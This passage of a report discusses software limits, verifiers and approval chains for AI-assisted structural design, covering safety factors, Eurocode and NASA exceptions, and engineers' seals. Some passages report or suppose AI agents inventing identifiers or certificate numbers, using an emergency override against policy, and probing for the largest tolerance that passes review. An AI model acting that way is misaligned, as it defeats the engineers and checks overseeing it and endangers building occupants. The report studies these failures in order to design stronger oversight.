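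Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested small gates of this kind in a simulated airline help desk. Each gate read the agent's proposed command and the current booking records, then allowed the command or rejected it with a reason. Without gates, the booking software executed any well-formed command, and 78% of failures by GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, left a wrong record without raising an error. Four gates raised that model's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. With GPT-5.2, the rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that result comes from only five runs per task, and the experiment was not repeated.

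In one of their tasks, which resembles the altered beam problem, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. With the gates, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 handled the task correctly in 16 of 16 runs, against at most 1 of 16 without them, because the gate looked up the booking instead of relying on the customer's account. A verifier that takes the live load from the baseline likewise does not rely on the AI's account of the load.

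The gates that Reddy and colleagues built fail open, so if a gate crashes, the command goes through. They chose this so that a software fault would not block valid commands, which is defensible for airline bookings. In a structural design, the same fault would let an unchecked beam into the drawings, so the pseudocode blocks the change whenever the verifier does not finish.

A rejection should also include guidance on what the AI needs to fix. In one airline task, the software gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which never found a permitted plan and failed all five runs. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the agent write a plan that software verifies before any action. If the software later blocks a step, the agent uses the verified plan to return to a permitted route. The paper reports no policy violations and 1.7 times the average task success of the best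 alternatives. For a beam, the equivalent guidance can be as simple as "utilisation 1.09 at the stored live load of 15 kN/m; increase the section".

### What the limits should cover

*Read-only tables.* Loads, partial factors, material strengths, supports and buckling lengths belong in tables that the AI can read but not write. Each entry should list its source, and each partial factor should also list its country and code edition. The AI can still submit a change request, which goes to whoever is responsible for that value. The analysis must take its inputs directly from the tables, because if the AI builds its own computer model of the frame, it can set a support to "fixed" there regardless of the table's entry.

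*Code minimums.* No member or connection may exceed a utilisation of 1.00. Codes also limit things other than strength, such as how far a beam may sag or how little reinforcement a concrete section may have, and the verifier must include those limits too.

A one-way rule lets the AI raise a margin but not lower it. The rule has to apply to the recomputed utilisation of every member and connection, not to section sizes, because a bigger beam adds weight to the columns below and can shift load within the frame. One-way rules work badly for inputs. Assuming a heavier roof looks cautious when sizing the roof beams, but it makes wind uplift look less dangerous than it is, because weight helps hold the roof down in a storm. Locking an input is therefore safer than letting the AI move it in the direction that seems conservative.

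The pseudocode's tolerance of 0.01 relaxes the rule slightly, so that trivial trims don't need a person.

*Caps on total reduction.* According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and enforce rules for agents, monitoring during operation gives guarantees over only one step or a short sequence of steps. For structures, comparing each proposal with the original baseline catches small changes that add up over many steps. The pseudocode blocks a proposal if a member's utilisation would rise more than 0.05 above the baseline, until someone issues a new baseline. A firm might also cap the share of members whose utilisation may rise at all, since an optimiser could otherwise add 0.01 to each of 300 beams without triggering a referral.

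*Refusal when evidence is missing.* A proposal that relies on stronger steel needs the mill's certificate, and one that changes a connection needs a calculation for the bolts. Yarmohamadi's master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, *Human-in-the-Loop Decision Support and Visualization for LLM-Assisted Structural Simulations*, describes a system in which a language model collects the details of a beam from an engineer and passes them to a structural analysis program. The system asks for any missing details, requires the engineer's confirmation before it runs, and rejects requests outside its scope. It did so correctly in five case studies, all on very simple beams.

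The review program should fetch the evidence from a source that the AI cannot write to. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites measurements in which agents invented user identifiers to get past an authentication check, and found other unsafe routes after software blocked the direct one. An AI that needs a certificate number to proceed might likewise invent a plausible one.

Some rules govern the order of actions, such as "issue no drawing until the verifier has run on this exact version". *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, a program that lets developers write such rules and prevents a model from generating commands that break them. Conformance to the written rules was 100% on several benchmarks, but this does not show whether they were the right rules.

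### The altered beam under these limits

The AI cannot write to the load table, so its proposal to reduce the altered beam's live load goes to the client and the engineer as a request. The verifier checks the smaller section under the stored load and calculates a utilisation of 1.09, so the review program blocks that section.

Suppose the AI then drops its request for a lower load and tries other sizes:

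| Plastic modulus (mm³) | Utilisation at the stored load | Rise from original | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850,000 | 1.09 | 0.164 | Block: fails the code check |
| 900,000 | 1.03 | 0.103 | Block: fails the code check |
| 940,000 | 0.99 | 0.059 | Block: exceeds the cap on total reduction |
| 950,000 | 0.98 | 0.049 | Refer to a person |
| 990,000 | 0.94 | 0.009 | Pass |

The limits also stop the same change when it is made over three rounds. A person must review the 950,000 mm³ beam of round 1, and even if that person accepts it, the review program blocks the 900,000 mm³ beam of round 2.

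The table also shows a weakness. An AI that can resubmit any number of times will find the smallest beam that passes without review, about 990,000 mm³ here, and can do the same for every beam in the building. Whoever sets the automatic tolerance should assume that the AI will use all of it.

### A repair loop tested on 44 structures

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) at Fuzhou University in China ran the fullest test of a verifier inside an AI design system. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* describes their system, in which a language model proposes dimensions and materials, structural analysis software calculates the forces, and a checker compares the results with code limits. They ran each of the 44 cases, which covered five structure types, ten times with DeepSeek V4.

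Two repair loops follow the first proposal. The code-repair loop starts if the checker finds a violation. The software adds each violation to the prompt, with its size and which way to change the design. For example, if a beam sags 21% more than allowed, the prompt includes an instruction to deepen the section or raise the material grade. The model revises its proposal and the software recalculates, for up to ten rounds.

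The system scores each design out of 100 for safety, economy, structural efficiency and sustainability, and combines the scores into a total. If a design meets the code but its total is below 70, or its safety or economy score is too low, the refinement loop starts and the model produces three alternatives. Each changes the weakest aspect by 10% to 30%, with the span and load held constant, and the software analyses all three. In the automated tests, the software kept the one with the highest total. Under the loop's rules, the model may not shrink the section or downgrade the material when the safety score is below 75. When the economy score is below 70, it may not upgrade the material or shrink the section by more than 25%. If both scores are low, safety takes priority.

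Luo and colleagues also ran the same model without the loops in three set-ups: a single prompt, one agent with access to all the tools, and the full team of five agents. Each set-up produced code-compliant designs in 56.8% of runs. Extra agents and tools did not improve compliance until the verifier's results went back into the design. With both loops, compliance reached 98.6%.

| Structure type | Cases | Compliant without the loops | Compliant with the loops |
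|---|---|---|---|
| Simply supported beam | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Cantilever beam | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Continuous beam | 9 | 55.6% | 100% |
| Truss | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Frame | 9 | 0% | 93.3% |

The remaining 1.4% is about six runs out of 440, all of them frames. In these runs the arrangement of beams and columns was at fault, and the loop could change only their sizes. After ten rounds the system stopped, marked the design as failed, listed the outstanding violations and left the decision to the engineer. When the concrete-barrier system of Wang and colleagues runs out of rounds, it instead returns the best design found so far, which an engineer in a hurry could mistake for a finished design.

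The loops also reduced the safety margin, which is some cause for concern. The mean of the lowest safety factor in each design fell from about 10.4 without the loops to 6.7 with them, a drop of 35%, while the average volume of material fell by 5.8%. Luo and colleagues infer that the model had been meeting the code by making sections far too large and that the loops trimmed the surplus. That seems right, and 6.7 is still several times the factor of 5/3 in the old American steel codes. Nobody had approved the oversized sections, so the loops did not override an engineer's decision. However, the mean does not show how low the safety factor fell in the design with the smallest margin.

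The system's own safety score moved the other way, rising from 76.7 to 83.8. The score combines checks on strength, stiffness and detailing, so it can rise as violations disappear even while the average surplus strength falls. An approver who saw only the compliance rate and the safety score would conclude that the designs had become safer in every respect. Compliance and margin are different targets, and a loop that reacts to violations and scores has no mechanism for preserving a margin that neither of them measures.

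Luo and colleagues also tested the system on nine of the cases with one part removed at a time. Compliance fell from 100% to 71.1% without the code-repair loop. It stayed at 100% without the rules that restrict the refinement loop, including the rule about a safety score below 75, and the average total score went from 72.4 to 72.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This suggests that on simple structures the verifier secures compliance without help from those rules. The rules may still protect margin, but the published comparison can't settle this because it gives compliance and the total score but no safety factors. The model could have traded strength for economy in all nine cases and left both figures almost unchanged. The test also included no hard limit enforced in software. Luo and colleagues call the refinement rules soft constraints, and even the "hard constraints"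 of the code-repair loop are text in a prompt. A fair test would enforce a one-way rule in software, run the loop with and without it, and compare the lowest utilisation margins. Nobody appears to have done this yet.

The structures were all two-dimensional and of a kind that springs back fully when unloaded, and the research team used a script at the points where a person would normally confirm the inputs. Compliance stayed at 100% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced the original model, but that test covered only five cases and 15 runs.

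### When the model prepares the inputs

The language model in the Fuzhou system designs, but an aerospace project gave its model the narrower job of coordinating the work. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026), first released in March and published in a journal in July, describes a trial at GKN Aerospace in Sweden, which makes jet engine components. The model reads the company's written procedure, inspects the incoming data, writes short scripts and calls the company's verified analysis tools. Those tools do the engineering calculations, and engineers review the plan and sign off the results.

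The task was to process new loads for the structure at the rear of an engine's turbine. The engine manufacturer's data differed from the previous delivery in four ways, which the company recognised as typical. The file format had changed, and so had the names of the points where the loads act. Either change would stop an ordinary script or the analysis after it. The units had also changed from metric to imperial, and a separate instruction required the engineer to multiply all forces in one direction by 1.04. An ordinary script would miss both changes without giving an error message. If a program reads a force in pounds as newtons, the result is 4.4 times too small.

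The model, Claude Opus 4.6, handled all four correctly in each of ten runs. Two engineers also tried the system. One delegated the whole task and checked the result at the end, the other asked for one step at a time, and both got identical output. In another test, the researchers told the model to stop and report any mismatch with the written procedure instead of adapting to it, and it did so all ten times.

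If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each independent run, the chance of ten successes in a row is *p*¹⁰, which is 5% when *p* is 0.74. Ten successes therefore support, with 95% confidence, only a success rate of at least 74%. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues calculate that 29 consecutive successes are needed to support a rate of at least 90%, and 299 for 99%. They recommend at least ten before deployment and more for critical work. Any such result applies only to the model, prompt, tools and documents tested. The ten runs also came after the team had corrected contradictory documents and faulty tool descriptions, and had moved to larger models because smaller ones made mistakes.

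The trial covered one task, two engineers and one model. It also exposes a gap in the principle that the model coordinates and verified tools calculate, because the model's script applies the factor of 1.04 before the loads reach the analysis. If the script omitted the factor, the verified tools would correctly calculate the effect of forces that were 4% too low, without flagging an error. The test in which the model stopped and reported checked only whether it followed a prompt, so a firm that wanted a hard limit would need a separate program to compare the processed loads with the manufacturer's file.

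### The case for and against hard limits

Software does not get tired, so a hard limit checks the 400th revision of the week the same way as the first. A firm can test the limit before relying on it by running a thousand proposals with known answers through it, and can repeat the test after every software update. A prompt can also be tested, but the result is a success rate for one model and one wording. For a rule such as "no utilisation above 1.00", a correct program gives the right answer every time it receives the right numbers. The best gate that Reddy and colleagues tested blocked 161 commands, all of them correctly.

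Software limits are often criticised for enforcing only what someone wrote down. Reddy and colleagues accept this about their gates, which work only where the available data can settle the question. Data can settle whether a utilisation exceeds 1.00, but usually not whether a particular connection will hold the end of a beam rigid, because that calls for judgment about how the contractor will build it. The best response is to list the changes that are harmless and refer the rest for human approval. The people writing the rules then need to be right only about the few changes that pass automatically, and don't have to imagine every dangerous one.

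That reply does not cover changes that count as harmless only because the verifier doesn't check what they affect. For example, two steel sections can have the same plastic modulus although one is shallower and less stiff. If the verifier checks strength but not sag or vibration, replacing the stiffer section with the shallower one changes no utilisation, so the swap passes even though it makes the floor bounce.

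A more serious objection is that the limits rely on inputs that may be wrong. If the example beam's span is entered as 8 m instead of 11 m, its true utilisation is 1.75, but the software will report 0.93 and preserve that figure through every later revision. Locking the table makes this slightly worse, since an AI that noticed the discrepancy could not correct it, and an error in a table shared between projects reaches all of them. Defenders can answer that an unlocked design would rest on the same wrong span, and that a locked one at least gives a checker a single place to look. Luo and colleagues' system draws the structure, with its supports and loads, and asks the user to confirm it before the analysis. This might catch the mistake, but only if the user notices it.

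Hard limits also block sound designs. Another of the airline gates, which checked baggage charges, blocked 42 commands, two of them correctly. The structural rules in this section can fail in the same way. Suppose the client confirms that the floor will carry only 12 kN/m, and the engineer issues a new baseline with that load and the original beam. The beam's utilisation is now 0.80. The AI's lighter beam has a utilisation of 0.95 and meets the code, but the software blocks it because the rise of 0.14 exceeds the cap. The engineer can judge whether the loss of margin is justified and, if so, include the lighter beam in the new baseline.

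Wrongly blocked designs are easier to notice than wrongly passed ones, because someone is waiting for the blocked design, while a wrongly passed beam looks like any other. This is a reason to start with strict rules and loosen them on evidence of how often engineers overturn each rule's blocks. Any rule with a record like the baggage gate's should be rewritten.

Engineers may not wait for a faulty rule to be rewritten. If a rule is usually wrong, they learn to override it, and an AI with access to the same override may use it too. In the sample of violations that Lee and colleagues examined, the most common route was an emergency option, which the agent used in 52 of 178 runs after the software had blocked the normal one. The documents set out when agents could use the emergency option, and those conditions did not apply. The AI's tools should therefore not include an override for structural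 limits, and a person who uses the override should have to give a reason under their own name.

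## When a lower safety factor can be justified

Part of a safety factor covers what engineers do not know about a load or a material. If they measure the load or test the material, they can sometimes use a lower factor without making failure more likely. Hard limits that nobody could lift would force some owners to strengthen or demolish sound buildings. Engineers already have rules for exceptions when they assess old buildings and bridges, and in earthquake design and aerospace.

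### A 1940s beam that passes after tests

Lang (2025), in *EN 1990-2 ‘Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design’*, works through an example for the new European standard on existing structures. An owner wants to turn a 1940s industrial building into a cultural centre. The concrete floor beams span 6 m, and the new use produces a factored bending moment of 223.1 kNm in each. Without tests, the engineer assumes that the steel bars yield at 180 MPa and divides that strength by the usual partial factor for such steel, 1.15. Each beam's factored bending strength is then only 151.8 kNm, a utilisation of 1.47.

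The engineer next takes a sample from one bar and tests four pieces of it, which yield at between 301 and 312 MPa. On their own, the tests would support a design value of 299 MPa before any partial factor. But a single bar is weak evidence about all the others, so the updated calculation uses 260 MPa and assumes that strength varies by 8% around its mean, although the four pieces varied by only 1%. The partial factor then follows from the target reliability index (β), the variation (V) and the ratio of mean strength to design value, here 1.18:

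Partial factor = e^(0.8 × β × V) ÷ 1.18 = e^(0.8 × 3.8 × 0.08) ÷ 1.18 = 1.08

The 0.8 is a standard allowance for how much of the total uncertainty comes from strength. The factored strength rises to 233.3 kNm and the utilisation falls to 0.96, so the beam passes. Most of the gain comes from the stronger steel, but the beam also needs the lower factor to pass. With 260 MPa and the old factor of 1.15, its factored strength would be about 219 kNm and it would narrowly fail.

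The evidence is thin for such a close decision. A March 2024 draft of the standard, from the committee whose secretariat BSI provides, recommends taking enough samples from representative places to be statistically meaningful. Four pieces of one bar hardly meet that recommendation. The owner had wanted to limit the damage from testing, but an approver could reasonably ask for bars from other beams.

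The draft also restricts what an engineer may adjust. Load factors stay fixed unless a country's national annex sets conditions for changing them. The codes for each material can set conditions for adjusting strength factors. New parts of an old building must meet the rules for new structures. The final standard came out on 18 March 2026, according to LNEC, Portugal's civil engineering laboratory.

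*Appraising factors of safety in existing engineered structures* (2025), from Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers, sets out a similar procedure. Engineers first refine the calculation, then reduce partial factors where they know the loads and strength better than a designer could, and then consider how serious any remaining overload is. The aim is to avoid needless strengthening or demolition, and the carbon emissions from rebuilding.

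### Lower targets for existing structures

The factor fell in Lang's example, but the target index stayed at 3.8, the same as for a new building. Some codes also accept a lower target for existing buildings, mainly because of cost. Strengthening a beam on a drawing costs little more than the extra material, whereas strengthening a finished building may mean closing it and opening up the floors. In the JCSS table of one-year targets, the target for an ordinary building falls from 4.2 to 3.3 where extra safety is expensive and rises to 4.4 where it is cheap. The cost argument does not justify an AI trimming a new beam, because extra strength is still cheap at the design stage.

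*Safety philosophy for existing structures and partial factors for traffic loads* (Steenbergen and Vrouwenvelder, 2010) sets out two safety levels for existing structures in the Netherlands, both lower than the target for new ones. Repairs must bring a structure up to the first level, and the authorities must close any structure that falls below the second. The repair level is 0.5 below the target for new structures, which is roughly the gap between the Eurocode and older Dutch codes, so buildings that met the old codes do not all need rebuilding.

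Based on what Steenbergen and Vrouwenvelder call a crude study, cost alone would put the closure level for an ordinary building at a reliability index of 2.3. They raise it to 2.5 to protect the people inside, and no cost saving can justify going below that. The yearly chance of dying in an accident of any kind is about 1 in 10,000, and they require the risk from structural failure to be ten times lower. If a regular occupant has a 3% chance of dying when the structure fails, the yearly probability of failure can be at most about 3 in 10,000. Over 15 years, the shortest period the Dutch code allows for such buildings, that corresponds to an index of about 2.5.

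The table compares these levels with the targets for new buildings. *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice* (Vrouwenvelder, 2023) lists the Eurocode values and equates the JCSS table with that of ISO 2394, the international standard on structural reliability. STRUCTURE magazine (2022) gives the ASCE 7 value. The last column shows the values roughly converted to a common yearly basis.

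| Document | Ordinary building | Target β | Period | Failures per million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurocode EN 1990 | New | 3.8 | 50 years | 1.4 |
| JCSS and ISO 2394 | New | 4.2 | 1 year | 10 |
| ASCE 7 (2022) | New, where members bend or stretch before they break | 3.0 | 50 years | 30 |
| Dutch repair level | Existing | 3.3 | At least 15 years | 30 |
| Dutch closure level | Existing | 2.5 | At least 15 years | 400, after rounding |

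The Eurocode target reliability index rises to 4.3 over 50 years for buildings with more severe consequences. The ASCE 7 limit for the next category above ordinary buildings is 12.5 failures per million a year, if the damage would not spread widely.

The safety levels in the table are not directly comparable between codes, because each code assumes its own probability distributions for loads and strengths. An old Dutch building that just meets the repair level is therefore not necessarily as safe as a new American one, even though the two look about equal in the table. For the same reason, an AI proposal should not combine one code's target with another's factors. The period also makes a large difference. A design with a reliability index of 3.8 over one year is about 50 times as likely to fail in that year as one with an index of 3.8 over 50 years.

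Measured loads can also replace assumed ones. Steenbergen and Vrouwenvelder derived their factors for short bridges from truck weights recorded on a Dutch motorway in 2004, with an estimated two million trucks a year. Bridges on Dutch motorways need a reliability index of 4.3 when new, 3.8 after repair and 3.3 to stay open.

### Earthquake design under independent review

In performance-based design, the engineer replaces some of the code's general rules with a detailed demonstration of how a particular building will behave. It is common for tall buildings in earthquake zones. The engineer simulates the building in a series of strong earthquakes and records which parts yield, how far each storey moves and whether the frame stays up. The results may show that the building needs less strength than a general rule would require.

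ASCE 7 requires reliability broadly in line with its targets. For earthquakes, STRUCTURE magazine (2022) gives the target as a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years, or about 200 per million a year. The target for other loads is stricter, at 30 per million a year, even though it counts the failure of any single member rather than only collapse. The general reason, according to JCSS, is that high reliability becomes prohibitively expensive when a load is very uncertain.

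The knowledge that justifies a lower safety factor here comes from a computer model, which can be wrong in ways that don't show in its results. Independent engineers therefore review the choice of earthquakes, the model and the results, and the building authority decides whether to accept the design. Without that review, a designer has no basis for departing from the general rule.

### Tested spacecraft

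Aircraft structures commonly have a safety factor of 1.5 on the largest load expected in service. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) sets a minimum of 1.4 against breaking for metal structures, less than the 5/3 against yielding (permanent deformation) in the old American steel codes. NASA can accept the lower factor because its engineers usually test the structure. If they test a second copy, they load it to 1.4 times the expected maximum, and the factor against yielding can be as low as 1.0. If they test the structure that will fly, they load it to only 1.2 times the maximum, and the factor against yielding rises to 1.25 so that the test does no damage.

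Testing can justify a much lower safety factor. On robotic missions, unpressurised glass needs a factor of 3.0 if engineers test it and 5.0 if they rely on analysis alone. The *Mechanical Specification* from Sandia, a US national laboratory, similarly requires a factor of 1.5 against breaking for tested metal and 2.0 for untested metal. The European space standards body, ECSS (2019), defines one factor for doubt about how well the mathematical model represents the structure and another for doubt about how mature the design is.

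NASA does not automatically accept a larger factor in place of a test. The team must also show, for example, that the structure is simple and its loads are well known, or that it closely resembles one that passed a test. All of NASA's factors assume well-defined loads and tightly controlled manufacturing. Few buildings meet those conditions, since their loads change with their tenants and nobody builds a duplicate office block to test to failure. Using 1.4 in a building because spacecraft use it would mean adopting the factor without the tests that support it.

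A NASA team that cannot meet a required safety factor must write a risk assessment and get the agency's designated technical authority to approve it before going ahead. The waiver records the reasons for a one-time exception, and later missions may not use it as a precedent.

### Which limits a project can lift

These practices suggest a rule for AI proposals. People on a project may lift a limit the project set for itself, but they may lift one set by law, the building code or a public authority only through a process the code provides.

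| Limit | Can a project approver lift it? |
|---|---|
| Utilisation of 1.00 for a new member | No |
| Load factors and target reliability | No; the code or a public authority sets them |
| A minimum that protects human life, such as the Dutch closure level | No |
| Block when the verifier has not finished or evidence is missing | No |
| Strength factor for an existing member | Only where the code allows it, with test results |
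| Stored live load | Yes, if the client confirms the use, but not below the code minimum |
| The firm's cap of 0.05 on the total rise in utilisation | Yes, for a named change |

IStructE's last step complicates the first row, because an engineer who considers the severity of an overload may accept an old beam with a utilisation slightly above 1.00. That may be reasonable where the engineer has measured the beam and the alternative is demolition. It does not justify an AI's proposal for a new beam at 1.05, because the designer can choose a bigger beam.

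If the client has confirmed the lower floor load and the code allows it, only the firm's own cap blocks the AI's lighter steel beam, and an approver may lift that cap. If the client still wants the original load, the beam fails the code check and nobody on the project may accept it.

The exception should apply to one member in one version of the design. The approver enters the exception in the review program, which still enforces the limit everywhere else.

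### Evidence for an exception

An approver who lifts a limit should have all of the following:

1. The exact change, with the member's utilisation before and after and the total loss of margin since the original baseline.
2. New data about the load or the material, including where, when and how many samples someone took. For a lower live load, this means the client's written confirmation and a way to keep the floor within it, such as a posted load limit.
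3. The code clause that permits the lower value, with the country and edition, and the reference period if the argument uses a target index.
4. The verifier's results for the old value and the new one, by the same method.
5. The consequences if the data are wrong, including who would be in danger and whether the member would sag visibly or break without warning. JCSS advises higher reliability for sudden failures.
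6. The conditions of the exception, such as an expiry date or regular inspections, and a statement that it sets no precedent.

Lang's beam could satisfy most of this list, but an approver should hesitate over the number of samples.

### Why the AI's confidence is not evidence

An AI model might output 99% confidence that the bars in the 1940s beam yield at 300 MPa. The tests suggest that this would be a good guess, but it would not have justified a lower factor. The formula for the factor uses the mean and variation of the steel's strength, and both have to come from tests on steel. A model's confidence depends on its training and its prompt, and neither contains a measurement of those bars.

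A good record on ordinary designs does not justify a lower safety factor. Committees set partial factors without counting human error, so a designer who makes fewer errors has not reduced the uncertainties that the factors cover, such as the load on the floor and the strength of the steel. A tool that has sized 1,000 floors without a calculation error probably calculates well, and a firm might reasonably spend less time checking its arithmetic.

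The survival of earlier designs is even weaker evidence. At the ASCE 7 target failure rate, 1,000 buildings would have an average of 0.06 failures in two years. If the AI had made every building ten times as likely to fail, the average would be 0.6, and there would still be a 55% chance of seeing no failures.

Past success can help justify a lower safety factor under strict conditions. NASA accepts a comparison with an earlier structure only if that structure passed a test, the results matched the analysis, and the two structures are alike in design details, build quality and critical loads. The European draft allows an old building's history as evidence if the building has performed well for long enough, careful inspection finds no significant damage, and the engineer understands how the building could fail. Both rules concern the structure, not the reputation of a human or AI designer.

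### Are code factors wasteful?

Some engineers think that code factors waste a lot of material. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, calculated the reliability index for 810 combinations of materials, types of failure and loads. The target was 3.8, but the results ranged from 2.4 to 4.5 under one of the three load formulas that countries may choose. They regard this scatter as an inefficient use of resources and a major obstacle to sustainable building. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, found a wider range across countries, from 2.9 for a floor slab in Latvia to 6.8 for a masonry wall in the United Kingdom.

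Defenders of the reserve answer that a member with a reliability index of 4.5 looks wasteful only when judged against the uncertainties in the calculation. As Hansson argued, a safety factor also protects against errors in the theory and unforeseen failures, which the index leaves out. Köhler and colleagues can reply that the other two load formulas give a lower average index, about 3.5 instead of 3.7, and that about 20 years of use have produced no evidence of more failures. But structural failures are rare, and human error causes so many of them that a difference of this size would be hard to detect.

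Köhler and colleagues make a good case that the reserve is in the wrong places, but they do not show that it is too large overall. When they recalculated the load factors to bring every design closer to 3.8, the factor on permanent loads fell from 1.35 to 1.19, while those on variable loads rose from 1.5 to 1.60 for floor loads, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow. They describe these values as preliminary. For Lang's concrete beam, using all the new factors changes the factored moment only from 223 to 222 kNm. An AI that adopted the lower permanent-load factor but kept 1.5 for the floor load would get 213 kNm, nearly 5% less, with no new knowledge about the beam. Because load factors are calibrated together, any reduction should be made by the committee that can change all of them.

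## Who must sign, in what order, and why

Someone has to decide whether the evidence justifies a weaker structural member. One signature is seldom enough, because the engineer who can best explain a change is badly placed to find its mistakes. An approval chain is the ordered set of people who must each accept a change before it takes effect, and each should answer a different question.

### The chain

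| Signer | Question | Competence needed | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Engineer who directs the AI system | Do I want this change, and can I explain it? | Experience of designing this type of structure; knowledge of the tool's usual errors | Rejects the proposal, rewrites the brief or stops the AI |
| 2. Independent checker | Does my own calculation support it? | Ability to design the structure without the AI; no part in this design | Withholds the check certificate; the design team cannot overrule this |
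| 3. Engineer of record | Will I answer for the whole structure with this change in it? | A licence for this place and this kind of work | Refuses to seal the design |
| 4. Regulator or outside reviewer, for some changes | Does the design satisfy the law or the owner's standards? | Specialist knowledge; independence from designer and client | Refuses permission to build |

Suppose the client has confirmed a floor load of 12 kN/m, and the AI proposes the lighter beam, which raises the utilisation from 0.80 to 0.95. The engineer who directs the AI signs first and should be able to explain what the project gains from the smaller section. The checker then calculates the utilisation from the drawings and the client's letter, and checks how far the beam sags, since a smaller section is usually less stiff. The engineer of record considers the rest of the building, including whether anyone was counting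 on the spare capacity for a later use of the floor. If the beam is in a higher-risk building in England, the Building Safety Regulator decides last, because this is a major change.

The directing engineer signs first so that nobody else spends time on a change the directing engineer would reject. The checker signs before the engineer of record because the engineer of record should seal a change only after the check is finished. If the engineer of record has already accepted the change, the checker is under pressure to agree. If anyone refuses to sign, the change goes back to the start, and a revised version needs every signature again.

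British highway engineers also separate technical advice from the decision. Under the *Departures Manual* (2022), an application to depart from a highway standard gets an administrative check, then an appraisal by a technical specialist, and only then a decision.

In a small firm, one licensed engineer may both direct the AI and seal the design, which can work if someone else does the check. In a large firm, the more likely problem is that the engineer of record first sees the design at step 3. CSI (2024), an American construction industry association, notes that people usually treat "engineer of record" and "engineer in responsible charge" as the same thing, and responsible charge means directing the work personally. So although the engineer of record signs third, they have to take part from the beginning.

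### Matching the check to the consequences

Who must check a design depends on the structure, so a motorway bridge needs a different checker from a garden wall. According to Designing Buildings' *Design and Check Certificates*, the UK government began to require independent technical approval for nearly all road structures after bridge failures around the world in the 1970s. Under the procedure in Standards for Highways (2002), an approval authority reviews the proposals, an independent checker checks the design, and the designer and checker each certify their work. Standards for Highways' *CG 300* (2025) now sets the check categories, and it has been updated again since.

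The Eurocodes have a similar scale, called design supervision levels, in an annex to the 2002 edition of their basic standard. Germany instead has a checking engineer (*Prüfingenieur*) review the structural calculations for larger or more complicated buildings. The state recognises checking engineers after long experience and an examination, and they often make separate calculations for comparison.

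| Scheme | Least demanding | Intermediate | Most demanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK highway check categories | 0 and 1: another engineer, who may belong to the design team | 2: a separate team, which may belong to the same firm | 3: a separate firm |
| Eurocode supervision levels (2002) | 1: the designer checks their own work | 2: other people in the same organisation | 3: a different organisation |
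| Germany | Simple buildings: usually no outside structural check | – | Larger or complex buildings: a state-recognised checking engineer |

The German arrangement gives the checker the most independence. On many projects the checking engineer acts for the building authority, and state regulations set the fee, so a checker can't win work by offering a cheaper, less thorough check. None of the three schemes sets a minimum share of errors that the checker must find.

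These checks are also part of the reasoning behind the safety factors. *Scope of FprEN 1990*, a summary from the Italian standards body UNI, lists adequate control and supervision among the assumptions behind the Eurocode design rules. For structures whose failure would have the most serious consequences, the 2002 edition of EN 1990 offers a higher load factor, but measures such as stricter supervision are normally preferred. That is sensible because adding 10% to the load would not make up for a designer entering an 11 m beam span as 8 m.

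The United States has no single national scale of this kind, but the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) is considering a definition that could support one. NCEES brings together the state licensing boards and writes a model law for them. Its *Motions to be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) include a proposed definition of a "significant structure" as one whose failure would put many lives at risk. Examples include emergency hospitals, schools for more than 250 people and assembly buildings for more than 300. A firm could use such a list now to decide which AI-proposed changes need an outside reviewer.

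*Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* (Cortis, Edman and colleagues, 2026), written for the federation Engineers Europe, proposes three risk tiers for AI-assisted work. The highest tier covers any use that influences design decisions or safety-critical elements, and calls for formal verification, traceable sources and independent review. Every margin-reducing change belongs in that tier, so separating a change to a shed from a change to a school also requires considering the consequences of failure.

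The parties should fix the level of check before design starts. Essex Highways' *Technical Approval of Third Party Structures Guidance for Applicants* has them agree the check category at the outset, in the same document as the structure's form and loads. A firm that waits until the AI has produced a design will be tempted to choose the level that suits the deadline. The firm should also ask which software the checker uses. A checker in a separate firm who runs the same AI model on the same inputs may repeat the model's mistake, so a colleague's hand calculation would then be the better check.

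### What a seal attests

In the United States, the engineer of record accepts a design by signing it and applying a seal, which is a stamp or its electronic equivalent. *What a PE Says with their Signature and Stamp* (2023), a guide from the National Society of Professional Engineers, describes the seal as a legal statement that the documents come from work under that engineer's responsible charge. The seal also certifies that the work is competent and meets the standard of care, which is the skill and care that engineers ordinarily use in similar circumstances.

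Neither meaning amounts to a promise that the design is free of errors. The legal statement is about how the design was produced, so a seal can be false even if the beam is strong enough. The State of Oklahoma reports that in January 2026 its licensing board heard a case, not involving AI, and found against a firm that had presented engineering plans to clients and permitting authorities as the product of lawful responsible charge. An engineer who had left the firm in 2023 told the board that the plans were not his work and that he had not authorised them.

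NCEES's model law defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision of engineering work. NSPE's *Responsible Charge* adds that the engineer takes an active part from conception to completion, and makes the engineering decisions personally or directs the people who make them. Reviewing drawings after someone else has prepared them, without involvement in the design, does not meet the definition.

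An AI agent with access to an engineer's files may also have access to the engineer's electronic seal. NSPE advises engineers to keep sole control of their electronic seal and lists letting others apply it as a common mistake, so the firm should store the seal where no agent can use it.

### NSPE Case 24-2

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied the definition to AI in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. Engineer A, a licensed environmental engineer, had to write a report on a contaminant and prepare plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure. The mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts had recently retired. Engineer A used AI for both tasks, including a newly released drafting tool that Engineer A had never used before.

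Engineer A checked the report thoroughly and compared its key facts with journal articles, but gave the plans only a cursory review and made a few adjustments to suit the site. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and left out safety features that local regulations required.

The board's conclusions differed for the two tasks:

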